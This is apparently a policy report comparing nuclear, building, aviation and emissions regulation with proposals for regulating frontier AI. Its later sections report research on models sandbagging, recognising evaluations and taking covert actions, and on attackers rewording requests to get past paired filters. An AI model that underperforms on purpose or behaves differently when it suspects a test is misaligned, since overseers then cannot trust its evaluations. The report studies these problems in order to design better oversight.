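In 2001 the NRC learned that some reactors had cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. It asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but after considering risk estimates the agency let it run until 16 February 2002.

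In March, workers found that boric acid from a leaking nozzle had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, was holding back the high-pressure coolant. The lining held and nobody was hurt. The NRC later estimated that the chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown was about 6 in 1,000, which is 600 times the largest increase the agency would normally consider under Regulatory Guide 1.174.

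The decision to wait was a poor use of PRA. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so the agency used its guide for licence changes and did not always follow it. The NRC underestimated the risk, and even its estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. The analysis focused on cracked nozzles and missed the corrosion of the lid. The plant's owner later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and no calculation could have corrected for information the company withheld.

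But the risk-informed decision did not cause the corrosion, which had developed over several years under ordinary inspections. Without PRA, the NRC would probably have found the hole about seven weeks earlier. The case is a strong argument against postponing an inspection because the estimated risk is small, since the inspection may be the only way to find out that the estimate is wrong.

### An extra layer of regulation

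The NRC has mostly added PRA to its older rules. Its 1995 policy said PRA should "complement" the deterministic approach, and required plants to keep following existing rules until the NRC changed them. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a plant that wants relief from a requirement has to request it, pay for the analysis and show that the change is justified. Even if it succeeds, the requirement usually remains in force for every other plant.

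PRA has itself become a requirement. For new reactors, the NRC requires the owner to develop a PRA, maintain it until the plant closes for good, and upgrade it as professional standards expand to cover more kinds of accident. This may be money well spent, since an outdated assessment could be misleading. But an owner that never applies to drop a requirement has to pay for the assessment on top of all the original requirements.

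Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, argue that defence in depth and safety margins often impose costs greater than their benefits. They think this conflicts with a 2024 law that requires the NRC to regulate efficiently, and that the agency should therefore rely more on cost-benefit analysis, using PRA to estimate safety. But they warn that PRA methods based on data from existing reactors are inadequate for new designs. Extra layers of protection would be most useful where risk estimates are inadequate, so removing them from new designs first would be risky.

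PRA gave the NRC a way to loosen requirements, which it had largely lacked before. The results have been modest because the agency chose to allow plants only small increases in risk and did not let them justify larger ones by the money they would save.

### Adapting the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the nuclear method most directly. Assessors work through a structured list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from a list of familiar dangers. For each hazard, they trace possible paths forward to harm and backward from harm to the system. They then place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as a likelihood "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", and record the assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results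 into a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of a harmful scenario by multiplying the probability that the system has a dangerous capability, the probability that somebody misuses that capability if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. If these are 50%, 10% and 1%, the scenario has a probability of 1 in 2,000. They prefer bands to precise figures because errors multiply too. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the true probability could be up to 27 times lower or 18 times higher (the 50% can at most double).

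Campos and colleagues propose using risk models to decide which test results should trigger stronger safeguards. For example, a company might tolerate no more than a 10% chance per year that its model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure, though the numbers in the paper are only illustrative.

One proposal is to connect test scores with real harm through a Delphi survey, in which experts give separate estimates, learn what the others think, and revise their answers. For example, the experts might say which hacking task, if a model could complete it, would indicate that the model raises a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points.

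In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate the yearly loss in dollars from attacks. They estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it does. They make these estimates first without AI and then for models that can solve increasingly difficult test problems, and combine them in a Monte Carlo simulation.

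In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They asked these nine about one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. That scenario alone could require 50 estimates from each expert, for ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For the other scenarios, they had a language model play five different experts and asked one human expert to check the results for implausible values.

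With the best models of October 2025, the estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. The decreases are hard to believe. Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to the simulated experts, which predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and often gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, excluding some of the rare but enormous losses that raise the average.

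The human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, with an average difference within 6%. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. The human estimates were not a reliable benchmark either. The human experts disagreed widely with each other about quantities, and one estimated a value for attackers using AI that was three times lower than the value without it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

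### Why AI is harder to model

Reactor analysts can look up how often diesel generators fail to start, but AI risk analysts have few comparable records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, and that estimates of the damage vary widely. The baseline for measuring AI's effect is also disappearing. Once most attackers use AI, analysts will need experiments with volunteers to estimate what attackers would have achieved without it.

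Unlike diesel generators, attackers also react to safeguards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a phishing attacker who uses what they learned from 100 failed attempts to design the next one. Suppose a developer has two filters that each stop 98% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, only 4 requests in 10,000 get past both. An attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings still has about a one in three chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse and share it. If both filters rely on similar models, the same trick may defeat both, much as contaminated fuel stops both generators, and attackers look for such shared weaknesses.

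AI systems keep changing. Developers retrain models and connect them to new tools, and a model may complete its task in a way nobody anticipated. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They add that analysts can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power station.

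Unlisted failures are therefore a bigger problem for AI than for reactors, and Davis-Besse shows that they can be serious even for reactors. The listed failures are also hard to combine. A risk model with ten uncertain inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might depend on each other, and Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume the inputs are independent. As in the shared fuel tank example, that assumption can make a system look several times safer than it is.

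*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers express a risk as a probability or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". This is reasonable while probability estimates are so weak, but a regulator can't add up several "moderate" risks or work out how much a particular test reduces them.

### Ranking without reliable totals

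The NRC's 1979 instructions suggest using weak estimates to compare requirements with each other, without relying on the estimate of total risk. This works best when the requirements address the same path to harm. Suppose nobody knows whether criminals will try to use a model for 100 attacks a year or 100,000, but identity checks would stop 60% of the attempts and a filter on the model's answers would stop 20%. Either way, the checks would stop three times as many attempts as the filter, and would prevent about three times as much harm if the attackers stopped by each are about equally dangerous.

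The comparison does not work if one measure prevents cyberattacks and the other prevents the release of a pathogen. The unknown number of attacks no longer cancels out, so the regulator needs at least a rough estimate of how large each danger is. A range is sometimes enough. If one measure prevents between 2 and 20 units of harm per year and another prevents between 0.01 and 0.5, the first prevents more harm wherever the true values lie. If the ranges overlap, the regulator should keep both measures for now and try to narrow whichever estimate could change the ranking.

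Some comparisons don't require probabilities. A fault tree can show the smallest sets of failures that would lead to a disaster, called minimal cut sets. A safeguard whose failure alone would lead to disaster deserves more protection than one of three that would all have to fail, unless the three share a weakness. If one test finds every fault that a second test finds, at least as reliably, the regulator can drop the second without estimating how much harm the faults would cause.

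Rankings of which factors add the most risk don't transfer well from one type of attack to another. In the nine cyber models, no single factor consistently accounted for most of the added risk. Help with breaking into a system was among the most important effects in some scenarios but appeared to make attackers less successful in others, possibly because of errors by the simulated experts. A regulator would need a separate ranking for each scenario and should check whether human experts agree with it before dropping any requirement.

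Even a correct ranking doesn't show how many tests to drop, because the least useful of ten may still prevent enough harm to justify its cost. To judge whether it does, the regulator needs some estimate of the absolute risk, even if it is only an upper limit. If a test would not be worth its cost even at that limit, the regulator can drop it without knowing the true risk.

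## Rules that set results instead of methods

Removing outdated requirements one at a time is slow, because somebody has to analyse and approve each change. A performance-based rule, which sets a result and leaves the method to the firm, should need fewer such changes, since a firm can drop an outdated method without approval. The idea dates back at least to Hammurabi's code, which required Babylonian builders to make the walls of a house solid and left the rest to them.

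Suppose a regulator wants each of two factories to cut its emissions by 50 tonnes a year. A filter would achieve this for $5 million at either factory, but the first factory could get the same cut by switching fuels for $1 million. Requiring the filter would cost the factories $10 million in total, while requiring only the cut would cost them $6 million. If somebody later invents a cheaper method, a rule that requires only the cut lets both factories adopt it without waiting for the regulator to rewrite the rule.

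The saving depends on the regulator being able to measure the cut. If the new fuel removes only 20 tonnes and nobody notices, the factory has saved $4 million by polluting more. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that such a rule can "only be as good as a regulator's ability to monitor outcomes".

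*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) summarises a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen agencies. Some results are easy to measure, such as smokestack emissions, which a continuous monitor can track. For a reactor meltdown or a fire in a large building, the firm has to predict the result with a model. One participant worried that this would lead to "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms choose data and assumptions that make their own plans look safe. Several participants thought performance standards were better than prescriptive ones in most situations, but Coglianese and Nash searched for systematic studies comparing the two and found none. The safety achieved by prescriptive rules can also be unknown, since a regulator may never have checked how much the prescribed equipment provides.

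### New Zealand's leaky homes

In 1993 New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code, hoping for cheaper and more inventive construction. Builders could use an "alternative solution" if they persuaded the local council or a private certifier that it met the code. According to May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004), the law did not require inspections during construction.

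Mediterranean-style houses soon became popular, with no eaves and with plaster or fibre-cement cladding over a timber frame. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* why so many of them rotted. New Zealand gets much more rain than the Mediterranean, and wind drove the water into cracks and joints. Many of the walls had no cavity behind the cladding, so the water could not drain, and from 1995 builders often used untreated timber. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built from 1992 to 2008 had the problem, with a central estimate of 42,000 homes and a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

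When a house is finished, nobody can measure whether its walls will stay dry for decades, so officials had to predict it. May reports that neither the councils nor the certifiers could do this when builders used alternative methods. The code was little help because it had no objective about providing shelter and few details about keeping moisture out. Developers could also choose a lenient council or a private certifier, which lowered approval standards.

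The old rules might not have prevented the leaks. British Columbia had similar trouble with new materials under a different system. May thinks New Zealand would probably have had the problem under its previous regime too, but would have caught it before it became a crisis. Two official inquiries criticised how the new system worked but still endorsed performance-based regulation.

Layton argues that the reform could have been worth its cost. Layton converts the repair bill to 1991 prices, discounts it at 8% a year, and subtracts taxes and the cost of leaks that would have happened anyway, which leaves about NZ$1.4 billion. New Zealand put up NZ$77 billion worth of buildings from 1993 to 2005, so Layton calculates that a productivity gain of about 1.8% would have covered the loss. But this calculation discounts the repairs and not the buildings. If we discount both, and assume that construction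 was spread evenly over the period, the required gain is about 3.3%. Neither figure includes the harm to residents' health, and Layton doesn't show that productivity rose by either amount.

Liability can partly make up for poor measurement, because a builder who has to pay for leaks has a reason to prevent them. But in New Zealand, many of those responsible had gone out of business or could not be found by the time owners sued, and councils had to cover the missing shares. The New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026) describes a bill that passed its first reading in July. The bill would make each party pay only for its own share of a defect and would require warranties for most new homes. An insurer that backs a warranty has a reason to check the work. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the country's building controls,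 advises against returning to the traditional institutions, which it considers inherently conservative. It recommends new ones that can decide whether to allow a technology when nobody can measure its performance accurately in advance.

### Volkswagen's emissions test

A laboratory can measure a car's exhaust in an afternoon, so American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, looked well suited to performance-based regulation. Volkswagen evaded the limits by programming its diesel cars to recognise the laboratory test and fully control their emissions only while it lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much as people had assumed from the legal limits. The deception lasted seven years, according to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. Regulators discovered it only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to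 test two of the cars on the road.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had seen a similar case in the 1990s. Its laboratory test for truck engines measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and load, then averaged them. The engines passed, but on the road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mixture to make the engines more responsive, which raised emissions. The manufacturers disputed the EPA's accusation and settled out of court. In Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, Coglianese and Nash argue that the agency could readily have anticipated the Volkswagen scandal from this case.

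Volkswagen's software was already illegal, so a stricter prohibition would not have helped. Testing a few cars on ordinary roads each year would have.

A test can also mislead when nobody cheats. The first American performance test for airbags used a crash dummy the size of an average man. Manufacturers designed airbags that protected people of that size, but the bags inflated so forcefully that they killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators now require dummies of several sizes.

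### The 2017 rules for small aircraft

In 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the mature, prescriptive rules in Part 23, which covers small aircraft, with performance-based standards. FAA-sponsored studies had found that the old rules were based on outdated technology and slowed the approval of new designs, including safer ones. The new standards, set out in *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), took effect in August 2017 and apply to aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds. One new rule replaced 32 old ones on the design and placement of instruments and equipment. It requires, in general terms, that markings be conspicuous and make each instrument's function clear.

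Most of the detail moved out of the regulation and into "means of compliance", detailed design standards that a manufacturer proposes and the FAA must accept. A manufacturer can write its own, use the old prescriptive rules, or use standards from ASTM International, a private body whose committee includes manufacturers and regulators. In 2025 the FAA reviewed ASTM standards as a way to comply with 65 sections of Part 23, and attached extra conditions to some of them. The committee can update its standards faster than the FAA can rewrite a regulation, but it can make them stricter as well as looser, and they could accumulate detail as the old rules did.

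The first three years went badly, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Certification* (2020). After accepting a first set of ASTM standards in early 2018, the FAA did not accept or reject any more until September 2020, although ASTM issued four updates in the meantime. One applicant waited two years for full approval of its means of compliance. Staff at one FAA office said another applicant had to produce ten times as many documents as under the old rules, mainly to show which standard satisfied which regulation. By July 2020 the FAA had approved 11 modifications to existing aircraft and no new aircraft. Some staff also checked designs against the repealed prescriptive rules, in case the new ones had left out something important.

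GAO reports that the FAA has since published guidance and a table linking the standards to the regulations, and that approval times had fallen by March 2025. The FAA had also issued no exemptions or special conditions for aircraft under the new rules. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because a manufacturer needs an exemption mainly when a prescriptive rule doesn't fit its design.

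It is too early to know whether the new rules have made flying safer, because very few of the aircraft are in service. If 200 of them each flew 200 hours a year, and older designs had one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, the new aircraft would have about four fatal accidents in ten years at the old rate. Halving the risk would reduce that to about two, but chance alone could easily produce the same difference.

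### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. The Boeing 737 MAX, a much larger aircraft than those under Part 23, shows how this can fail. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

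The relevant rule set a result by requiring the manufacturer to show that failures with worse effects were less likely. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond within seconds. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS.

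The same investigation cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf reported potential undue pressure. It makes sense to use a manufacturer's expertise, because it usually understands its design better than the regulator does. But the FAA's information about MCAS came largely from people whose employer would lose money if the findings were unfavourable. Licensed private evaluators of AI models could face similar pressure if developers choose and pay them.

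### Safety cases offshore and in the air

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. A platform can run for years without an accident and still be dangerous, so a regulator can't just wait and measure the result. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that each operator instead present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that its platform is acceptably safe. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992, and the Health and Safety Executive had to accept the safety case before an operator could run a platform.

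In a safety case, the operator has to explain why its precautions are adequate, and showing that it followed every rule is not enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, after which critics complained that detailed design rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of a system as a whole. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics of safety cases think they give false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and review.

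The loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, supports the critics' argument. It caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had completed the year before, should have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but the independent adviser and the Ministry of Defence had still accepted the work.

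Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, focused on the main risks, and written by the people who operate the equipment. Like other management-based requirements, a safety case can ratchet as the document grows. The extra pages in the Nimrod's safety case made the important hazard harder to see.

### From claims to evidence for an AI model

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case for a frontier model into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Their example is an "inability argument", which is meant to show that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone, or the model itself, tried to.

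Suppose a developer wants to release a model that people can use only through the developer's website. The objective is for the release to add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a cyberattack on the power grid that causes $10 billion of damage. The argument that the release meets this objective might rest on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
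| An attacker could not do this much damage with the model unless it could break into control systems with little expert help | Records of past attacks; interviews with grid engineers | An easier kind of attack that the experts overlooked |
| The model fails at such break-ins | Trials on a replica of a control system | A success by an outside team |
| The trials brought out the model's full ability | Repeated attempts with good tools; extra training on similar tasks | A large improvement from a new way of prompting |
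| This will remain true for a year | A safety margin for better tools and methods | A new tool that uses up the margin, which would require a new safety case |

The first claim is easy to leave out because most of the developer's work goes into the second. Without the first claim, even excellent trials could be irrelevant to the objective.

The argument also has to be very reliable. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of each of the four claims, and errors in them are independent. The probability that all four are true is then only 66%. If the attack has a yearly probability of 1 in 100 when any claim is false, the release adds a yearly risk of about 1 in 290, more than three times the objective. The reviewer would have to be over 97% sure of each claim to accept the release.

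Buhl and colleagues illustrate their method with a much stricter objective, which is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. To meet it, under the same assumption about what happens when a claim is false, the whole argument could have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong. No current evidence about AI models is that good. Buhl and colleagues say their outline is only an illustration and might not be sufficient even for near-future models.

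### Whether AI evaluations measure the result

An evaluation satisfies Coglianese's condition only if a model's test results show what it can or will do outside the test. Some tests no longer show this well because models now score near the maximum. The developer Anthropic, for example, uses Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions. With ten attempts at each challenge, its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.9% in February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% that September. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% with 30 attempts. Some of the last increase may come from the extra attempts, but Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated its cyber tests. Any stronger model will also score about 100%, however much more dangerous it is, so the test can still show that a model has passed a certain level but not by how much.

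A low score can be misleading too, because the result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's abilities. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a 29% success rate on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking challenges at about high-school level. That December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues) reported 95%, using ordinary prompting, standard tools and repeated attempts. The later team also had newer models, so better elicitation explains only part of the difference. But a regulator who relied on the first figure would have badly underestimated what attackers could soon do.

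A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute staged a contest between two teams. One trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and the other tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities, but further training on a single correct demonstration of the task did. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. That ambiguity matters less to a regulator who only wants to know what a model can do.

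Tests of behaviour have an extra weakness, because a model may act differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one example of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges and 50% for guessing. Both humans and models did better when the transcript showed a model using tools to carry out a task than when it showed a conversation.

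*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. Across 26 evaluations, this training cut the rate of such actions from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. The training may have worked well, but part of the improvement may disappear in real use.

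By early 2026, Apollo Research had examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model commented so often on being tested that Apollo thought the results would reveal little, and declined to give a formal assessment without substantial further experiments.

### A rule that accepts a test score

Suppose a law allows a developer to release any model that scores below 20% on a named hacking test. The developer then has little reason to try hard to elicit the model's full abilities, since a higher score could delay the release. It can comply by running the test once, with basic tools, and reporting the score honestly. Although the law would look performance-based, it would limit a test score rather than the attacks the public cares about.

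A dangerous test result is stronger evidence than a reassuring one. If a model breaks into a replica of a control system, it almost certainly has that ability, unless someone leaked the solution. If it fails, a more skilled tester might have got it to succeed. A rule could therefore automatically require stronger safeguards after a dangerous score, but require more evidence than a reassuring score before allowing a release. The difference is smaller for tests of behaviour, because a model that treats a scenario as fictional may misbehave in ways it otherwise wouldn't.

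In the earlier example, one model in ten had a serious fault, and a test costing 8 caught four in five of these faults, preventing 4 units of harm on average. If half of the faulty models it would have caught recognise the test and behave well, the test prevents 2 units at a cost of 4 per unit. That may still be good value, but the chance that a passing model has the fault rises from about 1 in 46 to 1 in 16. The regulator should keep the test but stop treating a pass as proof of safety.

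Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and the closest equivalent for AI is to compare evaluation results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use. Developers could look for covert actions in a sample of real tasks, and outsiders could test the released product without notice. These checks work for faults that occur fairly often, but they can't measure the risk of a rare catastrophe. For that, a regulator has to rely on an argument, such as a safety case, and be able to judge whether it is sound.

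### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose one way to regulate while measurement is still poor: start with broad principles under close oversight, and add specific rules later. They also urge governments to build up their own expertise quickly. Their proposal rests on seven assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, safety practices are immature, developers are best placed to improve those practices, developers' incentives differ from the public interest, regulators lack expertise and information, regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and developers can cope with uncertainty. They accept that a regime with more rules might be preferable if some of these assumptions are wrong.

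New Zealand's experience is a warning about the sixth assumption. Its councils and certifiers were no better at judging a builder's methods than a central authority might have been at writing detailed rules. The FAA's staff had far more expertise and still struggled for several years. Broad principles without capable reviewers would leave AI developers to decide what counts as safe, so oversight and expertise have to be in place when the principles take effect.

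The sequence also moves from general to specific, which could make it a ratchet. Regulators would add a rule whenever they learned something, and the proposal includes less about when to remove one. Guidance can have the same effect. Coglianese and Nash point out that codes of practice written to help firms meet a performance standard sometimes turn into the prescriptive rules that the standard was supposed to replace. An AI developer that departs from the official example of a good evaluation has to defend its choice, so most developers would probably keep following the example long after it became outdated.

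Starting with principles could make specific rules easier to remove. If a law requires developers to keep their models acceptably safe as well as to run a named test, the regulator can drop the test and the safety duty remains. The official who has to approve the change would find that less frightening than repealing a test that was the law's only requirement.

The seven assumptions could also support returning from a specific rule to the principle. A specific rule makes sense once regulators understand a risk and know which practice reduces it, but a new kind of model could make the risk unfamiliar again. Regulators would therefore have to check the assumptions regularly, not only when they wanted to add a rule.

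## Procedures that limit and remove rules

Officials rarely reconsider an old requirement unless a procedure requires it. They can also use a procedure to block a poor requirement before it takes effect and avoid the awkwardness of repealing it later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backfit rule does this, and it has forty years of results.

### The backfit rule

eCFR's *Backfitting*, from the US government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the current text. To impose a backfit, the NRC has to work through four questions.

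1. **Is it a backfit?** It is if a new rule, or a new staff interpretation of an old one, would change an approved plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation. For plants that received a construction permit after 21 October 1985, the rule applies from the date of the permit, so it covers changes during construction, which were so expensive in the 1970s. For older plants, it applies only from the operating-licence stage.
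2. **Does an exception apply?** The NRC can skip the remaining questions if the change would bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements, if it is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or if it defines what adequate protection means. The NRC has to document its reasons.
3. **Would the change substantially increase overall protection?**
4. **Does the extra protection justify the cost?** The NRC considers the cost of shutting the plant down for the work, the radiation dose to workers, and the risk that added complexity will make the plant harder to run safely.

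Including staff interpretations closed a loophole. A 1986 GAO report described disagreement over what counted as a backfit and found that senior managers needed to review staff demands before utilities had to comply.

At the plant whose two backup generators share a fuel tank, separate tanks would reduce core damage frequency by 48 per million reactor-years, and better maintenance would reduce it by 6. If the plant will run for another 25 years and core damage would cost $10 billion, the tanks are worth about $12 million and the maintenance about $1.5 million, ignoring interest. The NRC could order the tanks if they cost $3 million, but not maintenance that cost $4 million.

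The regulator might be unable to order the maintenance even if it cost only $100,000, because the rule requires a substantial improvement and this one is small. *Evaluation of Options*, a 2012 NRC staff analysis, quotes the agency's policy of not ordinarily requiring backfits with small benefits, "regardless of costs". The rule can therefore block small improvements that are well worth their cost, and blocking ten of them could add up to a substantial loss of protection.

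The rule also does little about existing requirements. The cost test doesn't cover backfits imposed before 21 October 1985, so the surge of requirements in the 1970s never had to pass it.

### Adequate protection and the 1987 decision

The NRC's original backfit rule, from 1970, had no cost test. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island complained that the rule had not made the NRC systematically consider whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985, the head of an NRC task force wrote that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have made plants less safe. The NRC added a cost test that year. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act never allows the agency to consider cost when deciding on a backfit.

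In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Judge Mikva, 1987), a federal appeals court rejected that argument but struck down the rule anyway. The Act requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection, and the court held that the agency may not consider cost when defining or enforcing that standard. Another section allows but does not require the NRC to demand more than adequate protection, so the agency may use cost-benefit analysis when deciding whether to do so. The court struck down the 1985 rule because the NRC had told it that the agency would weigh costs when setting a new standard of adequate protection. The agency rewrote the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version the next year, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

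How the NRC classifies a measure now matters a great deal. Suppose a modification costs $50 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm. The NRC must order it if it is necessary for adequate protection, and should otherwise reject it. The court accepted that adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, but neither the court nor the Act set a numerical limit on risk, so the commissioners have a lot of discretion.

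The case for a floor that ignores cost is that a plant's neighbours shouldn't have to live with an unacceptable danger because its owner is short of money. But the NRC can raise the floor without a cost test, and it is most likely to do so after an accident, when pressure to add requirements is strongest. In 2012, staff warned against a more obvious misuse, which is to reclassify a measure as necessary for adequate protection because it has failed the cost test. The NRC must decide whether a measure is necessary for adequate protection independently of its cost.

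### Filtered vents after Fukushima

In March 2011, operators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan struggled to release steam and gas from the small containments around three melting reactors. Pressure built up, hydrogen exploded, and radioactive material contaminated a large area. The United States had 31 reactors with similar containments, known as Mark I and Mark II. In March 2012 the NRC ordered their owners to install reliable vents. It classified the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to justify their cost.

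Those vents were meant to help prevent core damage and might not work after the fuel had melted. NRC staff therefore considered two upgrades. A vent strong enough to survive a severe accident would cost about $2 million per reactor. Adding a filter to trap radioactive material would raise the cost to about $15 million, plus maintenance.

Staff assumed that each reactor would have, once in 50,000 years, an accident in which the upgrades mattered. On that assumption, a filtered vent would reduce the public's expected dose by 8.2 person-rem a year. Staff valued each person-rem at $2,000 and discounted the benefits at 3% over the 25 years a typical plant had left, which gave a health benefit of about $290,000. They calculated the other benefits in much the same way.

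| Millions of dollars per reactor | Stronger vent | Vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Workers' health | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Property outside the plant | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Property at the plant | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Total cost | 2.03 | 16.13 |
| Net result | −1.25 | −14.8 |
| Net result if accidents are ten times as likely | +5.7 | −2.7 |

The filtered vent's benefits would match its cost only if such accidents happened about once every 4,000 reactor-years. Even with accidents ten times as likely and the value of a person-rem doubled, its benefits exceeded its cost by only about $350,000. Some outsiders also thought it would actually cost $30 million to $45 million.

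The damage estimate was just as uncertain. One of the main accidents that staff modelled caused $850 million of damage outside the plant, but $33 billion in a pessimistic simulation. Damage on that scale would raise the filtered vent's benefit to outside property from $0.6 million to $11.6 million.

Staff recommended the filters anyway. They argued that these containments would probably fail if the core melted, that the estimates of accident frequency were uncertain, and that most countries with similar reactors required filters or planned to. In March 2013 the commissioners voted 4–1 against ordering the filters, according to *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation* by Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear campaign group. Three of the four who voted against preferred to pursue filtering through a slower rulemaking. The Commission gave staff a year to prepare the technical case,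 according to an April letter (NRC, 2013).

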